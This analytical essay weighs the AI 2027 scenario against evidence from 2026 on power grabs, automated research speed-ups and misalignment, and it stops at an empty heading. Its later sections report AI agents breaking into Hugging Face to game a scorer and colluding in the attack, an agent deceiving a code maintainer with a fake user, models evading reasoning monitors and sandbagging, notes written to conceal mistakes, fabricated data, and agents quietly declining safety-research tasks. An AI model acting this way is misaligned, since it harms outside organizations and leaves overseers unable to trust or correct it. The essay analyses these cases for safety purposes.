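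Some committee members fantasize about taking over the world. Nobody tries it, partly because some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Every member can also read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can get its help with a secret plot. Researchers can read the models' reasoning, which protects against a scheming AI and would also give them a good chance of finding a hidden loyalty to an executive.

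Most of these safeguards protect committee members from one another, and would protect the public much less if the whole committee agreed to keep its power. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of a whistleblower. It mostly avoids deciding whether the Spec should serve all humans, only Americans or some compromise among the members' own views. *AI 202X*, a forum post about a game between people and AI systems with different aims, quotes this passage and describes a power grab as a risk in the slowdown ending.

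AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up control. A few members could take the matter to Congress, and power could then spread back to the public, or the committee could keep control indefinitely. By then its AI is aligned, so the outcome depends on what the committee wants and whether anyone can still stop it.

The slowdown ending still includes a misaligned AI, China's DeepCent-2, which secretly bargains with the American AI for a share of the resources in space. The AI Futures Project also says that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, so it is poor evidence that OpenBrain's method would work. But the committee would have the same power in a more realistic account of the technical work, provided the work eventually succeeded.

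### Obedient AI and a future nobody chose

In L Rudolf L's scenario *A history of the future, 2025-2040* (February 2025), AI does much of the AI research, yet neither a misaligned AI nor a dictator decides the outcome. Researchers largely solve corrigibility, the problem of getting a model to accept correction by its developers. By 2027 they can train a model to either allow or refuse changes to its goals. Anthropic shares the method with OpenAI and Google and asks the State Department to pass it on to Chinese companies, but the department refuses.

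In one scenario for 2028, Anthropic has AI systems that are superhuman at coding and at parts of AI research. They speed up progress less than the systems in AI 2027 do, because they have to wait for expensive experiments and their research taste doesn't seem vastly superhuman. Any rogue AI would struggle to defeat the many other AI systems and the people working with them.

In this future, AI systems do what people tell them to do. But billions of these obedient actions interact, and some ways of acting bring more power than others. Over time, the author writes, the world comes to reflect the answer to the question "what propagates fastest?" Human wishes still influence the result, but less than they would if people still understood the world and were needed to run it.

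The beliefs of political leaders can also protect people. In a reply to readers, L Rudolf L points to American leaders who see themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders who care about the continuity of their civilization. In the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party commits itself to the permanent existence of at least a billion Han Chinese. The reply compares the influence of such beliefs to the British campaign against slavery, which, by one historian's account, grew partly because slavery offended Britons' idea of themselves as a uniquely liberal people. This protection is fragile because the people it protects have no power to enforce it.

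This outcome is hard to call misuse, since nobody has to intend any harm, and the AI systems aren't misaligned either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a similar process value erosion, in which people willingly hand one task after another to more competent AI systems until they have little influence left. *A history of the future* therefore gives only indirect support to the claim that human misuse stays as dangerous as misalignment, but it does describe a coherent world in which automated research never makes AI takeover the main danger.

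Readers challenged several steps. One doubted the corrigibility result, because a model that realized researchers were testing whether it faked its goals might behave well only for the test. Another expected superintelligence less than a year after the automation of research. A third argued that an AI economy would be so rich that people could preserve their values at negligible cost, no matter how fierce the competition. The scenario also relies on luck to avoid a pandemic caused by terrorists.

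### Whether misalignment comes first anyway

People who rank misalignment first can accept that a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would be terrible, but they reply that a misaligned one would take power from the dictator along with everyone else. On this view, a power grab becomes a danger only once alignment is solved. Scher and colleagues think that today's training methods don't produce AI agents that people could trust not to disempower humanity if the agents were able to.

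The reply implies that the overall chance of a lasting power grab is (1 − *m*) × *g*, where *m* is the chance that misaligned AI takes over and *g* is the chance of a lasting power grab if it doesn't. If *m* is 50% or more, a power grab can't be the likelier of the two, even if *g* is 100%. If *m* is only 10%, a power grab is likelier once *g* exceeds about 11%. Much of the disagreement over which danger is greater may therefore be about how hard alignment is. The table shows what happens as alignment improves if *g* is 40%, an invented figure.

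| Takeover by misaligned AI (invented) | Lasting power grab | Either |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 28% | 58% |
| 20% | 32% | 52% |
| 10% | 36% | 46% |

Progress on alignment lowers the total in every row, which is a good reason to work on it. But it also makes a power grab more likely, because the AI is more likely to be one that a dictator could use. Below about 29%, misalignment is no longer the larger danger. A crossover could therefore happen and then reverse, leaving the people who give the AI orders as the larger danger.

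This all assumes that the two dangers come in the order the reply supposes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a human takeover could come earlier, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have a lot of power than to seize power alone. A president might need only something like Agent-3, which is misaligned but mostly does what it is told. In AI 2027, however, Agent-4 arrives six months after Agent-3, so anyone plotting with Agent-3's help would have to act quickly. A slower pace would give both plotters and alignment researchers more time.

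An early coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with the job, and can't easily have other people keep it under control at the same time. A misaligned system could then take the power for itself. If the AI handed power back to the plotters, that would be a sign that its alignment had worked. Preventing coups would therefore also prevent some AI takeovers, and it would be hard to decide which of the two risks to count those cases under.

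A deeper problem is that the reply assumes alignment is a single achievement. Training an AI to follow a few people's orders may be easier than training it to serve the public good. The people giving the orders can check whether the AI did what they meant. Nobody can do that for the whole public, and the Oversight Committee can't even decide who the public is. If obedience comes first, AI could be aligned well enough for a dictator years before it is aligned well enough for anyone else. By the usual definition, such an AI wouldn't be misaligned, since it would be doing what its developers intended. Misalignment would then offer no protection against the dictator, and the reply would fail.

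AI 2027 gives a reason to doubt that the gap would be so large. It argues that developers who can align an AI to particular people can very likely align it to the rule of law too. They could train military systems to refuse to take part in a coup, and research systems to refuse to change their successors' goals in secret. This doesn't require a theory of the public good, but the people in charge would have to choose to align the AI to the law rather than to their own orders, and a would-be dictator wouldn't. On this view, *g* depends less on technical difficulty than on who makes that choice and who can check it.

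Obedience may not be easy to train either. Agent-4 doesn't serve OpenBrain's executives any better than it serves the public, because training rewarded it for looking obedient on tasks that nobody could check. If real training fails in that way, an AI would follow a dictator's orders no more reliably than it would follow a constitution, and the reply would hold. Which danger is greater therefore depends on whether training can make AI systems reliably obey people less capable than they are.

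Severity might still support the reply, since Scher and colleagues regard misuse and even extreme power concentration as probably survivable, and misaligned superintelligence as the greater risk. But more than survival is at stake, because a regime could copy the values of its AI supporters unchanged for as long as it liked. Forecasts of AI progress can't show whether that is nearly as bad as extinction, because that is a moral question.

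Some precautions help with both dangers. Rodriguez and Cox summarize Kokotajlo's Plan A as aiming both to solve alignment and to keep unprecedented power out of a few hands. Axios reports that the plan's authors expect a slower pace to help with both problems and with job losses. Other precautions work against each other. MacAskill and his co-author want to spread data centres and chip production across democracies and keep the best AI available to many parties. This makes a coup harder, but each extra party with access gives thieves another chance to steal the weights and adds a competitor that has to agree before anyone can slow down.

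The best time to limit a future winner's power is also before anyone knows who will win. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it, so they could agree in advance to share. A country that already had an aligned superintelligence would no longer have a reason to make that deal.

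## How far automating AI research speeds up progress

The faster AI improves once AI systems do the research, the less time governments have to agree on limits and researchers have to work on alignment. In AI 2027, a model that works against its developers appears about six months after the superhuman coder, and Aschenbrenner expects about a year between systems that people can supervise and systems that they can't. If automation made research only a little faster, those months would become years, and safety teams could study each model before the next one arrived. From the evidence available by late 2026, AI was probably speeding up progress at Anthropic a good deal, perhaps by a factor of nearly two, though the company has kept most of the best evidence secret.

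### Why research might not speed up much

A shortage of chips for experiments might limit the speedup, and Aschenbrenner considered this the most important bottleneck. The AI Futures Project gives much the same answer as he does, that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. It also notes that half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. But companies bought far more chips in those years too, so this record doesn't show what researchers could do without more chips.

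Research taste may also be hard to automate, because finding out whether a research direction was a good choice can take months, which leaves little to train on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found signs of this weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported on a wider set of tests than METR had used before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their ability on tasks that a computer can check kept growing exponentially. Designing evaluations is a small part of AI research, but it is close to what a superhuman AI researcher would have to do.

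Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, add that inventions change the world slowly. Factories took decades to make good use of electricity because their owners had to reorganize the work around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually too. This is a good reason to doubt the rapid build-up of robots and factories in AI 2027's race ending, but a weaker reason to doubt the events of September 2027, which happen inside one company. AI companies are the first to use their own models, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the use of coding agents was growing faster among its researchers than among its other teams.

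These doubts led some forecasters to predict later dates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027's supplement on timelines, expected the superhuman coder in the early 2030s. METR's *Notes* include a simple model from February 2026, by Thomas Kwa, in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

Others doubted that automation would speed up progress much even if it came early. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from August 2025, surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human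 researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed. With 18 participants, the survey is only a record of informed opinion.

### Why automated coding gives 4 and automated research gives 50

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder makes algorithms improve 4 times faster, and six months later Agent-4 makes them improve 50 times faster. The first figure is low because coding is only part of the job. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 75 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it 100 times faster. The project would still take about 26 days because the other work takes 25, so it would go a little less than 4 times faster. Even faster coding would hardly help. To go 50 times faster, the company would have to finish the whole project in two days.

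An automated researcher can shorten the remaining 25 days by thinking faster. It can't make a training run finish sooner, but it can run fewer, better experiments. If a human team learns something important from one experiment in 20, and an AI with better research taste does so from one in two, the AI learns ten times as much from the same chips. Taste therefore matters more than the number of researchers, and a model that codes very well but lacks taste would get stuck at a small speedup.

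Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for the trade-off between researchers and chips, in which progress in algorithms is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling the labour alone makes progress about 46% faster. "Labour" here is best understood as working speed. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a tenfold gain is like every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, rather than each becoming a team of ten.

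The table applies Greenblatt's formula to the multipliers in AI 2027, with the supply of chips for research held fixed, and converts each multiplier into an overall pace of progress. If algorithms and computing power each supply half of ordinary progress, a multiplier of *m* gives an overall pace of 0.5 + 0.5*m*. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, or 5 if the company stops adding computing power.

| Stage in AI 2027 | Multiplier for algorithms | Overall pace | Labour needed on the same chips |
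|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 3 | 2 | 7 times |
| Superhuman coder | 4 | 2.5 | 12 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 13 | 350 times |
| Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 | 1,200 times |

Raising the multiplier from 4 to 50 takes about 100 times as much labour, which isn't absurd given 300,000 fast copies of Agent-4. But the formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips, though with diminishing returns. There may instead be a limit to how much labour can speed up progress on a given number of chips. If that limit were, say, tenfold, AI 2027's later multipliers would be impossible until the company built more data centres. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near a 1,200-fold increase, so believers and sceptics are both extrapolating.

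An explosion also requires the gains to compound. Suppose AI ability doubles in six months and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before (these numbers are also invented). Any number of doublings would then fit within one year, until a physical limit intervened. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, they fit within five years. If each takes 10% longer than the last, progress slows down despite the automated researchers. Small differences in how quickly ideas run out can therefore determine whether automation causes an explosion or a modest boost.

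### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

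METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and shows much less about the open-ended judgement on which an intelligence explosion may depend. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), however, described it simply as developing AI twice as quickly.

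The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

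The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress made a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that one could argue for this view from public models alone. Mowshowitz also recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

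### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning models were a change in the product that people could have made without help from AI.

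METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this estimate was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

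Tadepalli disputes the 80%. The computing power used for research is different from that used to train a finished model, and a company whose researchers suddenly worked faster would have good reason to give them more chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about 7 times as much labour on the same chips, but only 3 times as much if research compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He infers from this incentive that Anthropic added research compute, so better data could overturn the argument. If the argument is right, it supports the sceptics' view that chips matter a lot, and limits on research compute could slow an intelligence explosion.

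Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which suggests that AI helps them a great deal. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, and METR had found in March that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a standard set of tests. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued that, if the new code was as good as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed.

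Working back from METR's estimate, Cotra gets a much larger figure for how much AI speeds up labour. If AI doubles the overall pace, algorithms must be improving about 2 to 3 times faster, since AI doesn't speed up the growth in training compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas then run out sooner, so by now the figure may have to be about 10. Anthropic's employees informally report a similar gain, about 12 times, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. It defined a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI help in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours' work in every hour.

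Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and, like everyone outside the two organizations, saw only the version that Anthropic had redacted. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for the 80% figure. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on whether AI caused the acceleration, which is the most important question here.

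The assessment also casts doubt on what companies say about themselves. Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

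Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might reach the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### Inside OpenAI

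Kannegieter questioned Aschenbrenner's premises in *Lawfare* in 2024, when companies had no agents that could do half a day's research work alone. Such agents now exist, and OpenAI publishes estimates of how often they succeed, so the article is mostly of historical interest. The remaining question is how reliable the agents are.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents given tasks by researchers finish them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for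 users.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity. OpenAI's interns thus resemble an early superhuman coder with uneven skills, and they lack Agent-4's research judgement.

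In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue against the faster forecasts. METR's best-known chart shows how long a task models can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a person would need. Extrapolating it to the best models of September 2026 gives tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam finds that this is 133 times the length that OpenAI's internal data support (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length that Google's support (about 9 minutes), and that the gap has been growing.

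The comparison shows that benchmarks greatly overstate how dependable agents are in ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence that agents are useless for long tasks. Success rates fall quite slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that reaches 80% only on 12-minute tasks still finishes 46% of tasks about 15 times as long. If its work is easy to check, a researcher can give it ten half-day tasks, keep the four or five that succeed and still save a lot of time. If failures are hard to spot, the researcher may lose more time than the agent saves. Naam discusses two other objections, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

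### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later since it published AI 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion was 2028, and Astral Codex Ten put the rest of the team's medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. The project's December 2025 model then moved the dates later. The table gives median dates for the Automated Coder, except in the last row, which is for a superhuman AI researcher, a later and harder milestone.

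| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 (superhuman AI researcher) | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The AI Futures Project attributed the change in spring mostly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo now thought the length of the coding tasks AI could manage was doubling every 4 months, down from his earlier estimate of 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from handling three-year tasks to handling year-long ones.

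By August the project preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast was earlier because it also drew on other methods and evidence.

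In February 2026, the project checked its scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's one-year progression from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary count in July raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

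OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, while scores on a popular test of software repair fell well short of it. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that by the project's own estimate AI was giving researchers only 17% of the predicted boost. The 17% figure matters most for the crossover because it comes closest to measuring whether AI is taking over the research. A member of the project replied that the AI companies' revenue had since passed the forecast. That suggests AI is useful, but not that it speeds up research.

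METR's assessment led forecasters to shorten their timelines within days. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Under the group's fastest model, the acceleration implied by METR's figures had been less than 4% likely.

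The new date rests on several calculations. Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI helps them suggest mid-2028. But these calculations aren't independent, since most extend about a year of data, largely from Anthropic.

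### Two months ahead or five

Lifland and colleagues say that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027. They put it at 1.7 times, which is what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. This is an overall pace, so comparing it with the scenario requires converting it to a multiplier for algorithms. The half-and-half formula, 0.5 + 0.5*m* = 1.7, gives a multiplier *m* of 2.4. OpenBrain reaches that level around January 2027, when Agent-2 raises its multiplier to 3, so Anthropic would have been about two months ahead of the scenario in November 2026.

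A five-month lead would put Anthropic at April 2027 in the story, after the superhuman coder has raised the multiplier to 4. An overall pace of 1.7 implies a multiplier of 4 only if algorithms supply less than a quarter of ordinary progress. Cotra's assumptions put that share between half and two thirds, which would make the lead slightly shorter than two months. METR's baseline could explain a little of the difference, because AI was already giving some help in 2024 and 2025. If that help had raised the overall pace by 10%, an invented figure, the multiplier would now be about 2.7, still below Agent-2's 3. The five-month claim therefore depends on a different conversion from the half-and-half rule in the project's own supplement.

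Either lead is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If Anthropic is moving at 1.3 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the multiplier is about 1.5, which the story reached in early 2026. If the pace is 3 times the old one, the multiplier is about 4.2, and Anthropic is about five months ahead. With Tadepalli's lower share for AI and METR's central estimate, the multiplier would be below 1.9, and Anthropic would be roughly on schedule or behind it.

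AI could also match a forecast's speed-up multiplier without having the abilities the forecast assumes. The AI Futures Project's full model, adjusted to fit METR's figures, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. In its typical run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR found two months later that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, which is hard to reconcile with that run and is a good reason to doubt the February date. Anthropic's speed-up could instead come mostly from fast coding and constant help with small tasks. In that case, the stage between superhuman coding and superhuman research could last much longer than the five months in AI 2027, and people would have more time to work with models that are very useful but can't yet design their own successors.

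## Whether AI systems turn against their developers at this stage

More time with useful but limited models would help safety researchers only if the models weren't working against them. In AI 2027, three separate failures have to occur for models to do that: a model acquires aims its developers didn't intend, hides them, and passes them on to the models it helps build. By late 2026 there was strong evidence for something like the first failure, because AI agents had repeatedly broken rules, and sometimes broken into other organizations' systems, to do well on tests. The evidence on whether models hide such aims was mixed. The only evidence on whether they pass them on to successors came from experiments in which researchers had set out to produce a misaligned model.

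### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate for six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, but about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

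The test asked each agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, which the test's designers estimate is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to the summary of findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours they had a general way to fake a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. They spent days trying to defeat this check, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have hoped to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the first cheat would have succeeded.

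The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead because its own task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that decided against shutting down Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack. None tried to alert a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it.

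### Good marks or a long-term plan

In AI 2027, Agent-3 does whatever looks good to its overseers, while Agent-4 has lasting goals of its own and works against the company to achieve them. The agents in July mostly resembled Agent-3. They were trying to pass a test, and they tampered with records to fool an automated scorer. Greenblatt reported that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

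Some of the agents' behavior fits Agent-3 less well. Agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information that would help the others, sometimes after another agent had pressed them to. A model pursuing only its own score wouldn't do this, and Agent-4's aims also belong to the group more than to any single copy. But there are more ordinary explanations. Many of these agents believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they had little to lose, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases.

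Many of the agents also sought shared tools and access that might be useful later. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it found this motive in 66 of them. In AI 2027, further training turns such habits into goals in their own right. The July agents' behavior could be an early stage of this process, or it could develop no further.

Models acted from similar motives in other 2026 incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute counted 19 actions, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol.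 They included attempts to create fake online identities and to get malicious code into an open-source project. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported that in one case a Claude agent hid what it had done from the person who maintained the code and invented a second user to argue on its behalf. The agent deceived a human to finish the task it had been given, so lying to people isn't enough to mark a model as an Agent-4.

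Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server through a flaw in its software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access code, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and considered the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. Claude seems to have gone too far in trying to finish its tasks.

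The behaviour most like Agent-4's has come from experiments. Anthropic ran simulations to look for models that act against a user's instructions for a motive of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. An earlier Anthropic experiment, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, is more worrying because it suggests how an Agent-3 could turn into an Agent-4. Researchers trained a model in real coding environments, and it began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. The paper's title attributes this to reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. Learning to cheat on coding tasks may therefore change how a model treats the people who set them. One experimental model shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it happens in the models that companies release.

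### What would tell them apart

Several tests could distinguish a model that seeks good marks from one that is planning ahead. One is to convince the model that nobody is grading it, though this is hard to do. A model that seeks good marks would then have no reason to cheat, while one that is planning ahead would keep cheating.

Knowing which kinds of work a model does badly would also help. Agent-4 holds back only on the alignment work that might expose it. If a real model did much worse at safety research than at other research of the same difficulty, that would be a bad sign, especially if it gave up higher scores to do so.

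Something slightly like this has already happened, apparently for a benign reason. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a collection of cases that companies have reported, describes a stress test in which Anthropic asked Claude agents to invent new ways for models to be misaligned. One agent recorded its discomfort in its notes and declined, and later agents that shared the notebook also declined. The usual measures looked normal, and people took three days to notice. The agents were refusing a task they found objectionable, which is very different from protecting a secret plan. But they held back on safety research without routine checks catching it, and Agent-4 relies on being able to do the same.

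A third approach is to trace where a motive came from. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones, including how training produced them. METR's own investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the July behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It did not find a long-term plot, but it wasn't in a good position to find one, and a system like Agent-4 would leave as few traces as it could.

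### How readable models' reasoning still is

AI 2027 would be a more hopeful story if people could read the models' reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI's best models still reasoned in text. METR's investigators could follow the agents' reasoning in July, though it was terse and they weren't always sure what a phrase meant. The agents took great trouble over the record of their actions but hardly any over their written reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid using the reasoning in training. A model penalized for incriminating thoughts might learn to leave them out.

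Readable reasoning only helps if somebody reads it, but many of the July records ran to millions of tokens. METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and the investigators weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Companies are already in a position similar to the one in AI 2027, where Agent-3 monitors Agent-4, except that people can still check the original text.

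Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, said that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

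This is evidence about ability, like the fictional test that showed Agent-2 could survive if it escaped, because OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit is important because a plan to capture an AI company would presumably need a lot of reasoning. AI 2027 doesn't predict wordless reasoning until about April 2027, so its forecast could still come true. But monitoring could fail earlier, without any change in how models reason, if they learn to leave the thoughts that monitors look for out of their written reasoning.

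Models have also hidden things without being asked to. *Deviant Machines* reports that during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, copies of the model wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to conceal mistakes. One proposed inventing historical data and being transparent "only if asked". The model often followed these instructions, which people discovered because the notes were in plain language. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. Agent-3 learns to tell white lies by much the same process. Another internal model, asked for earnings data it couldn't obtain, made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart.

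### Whether misalignment could pass to the next model

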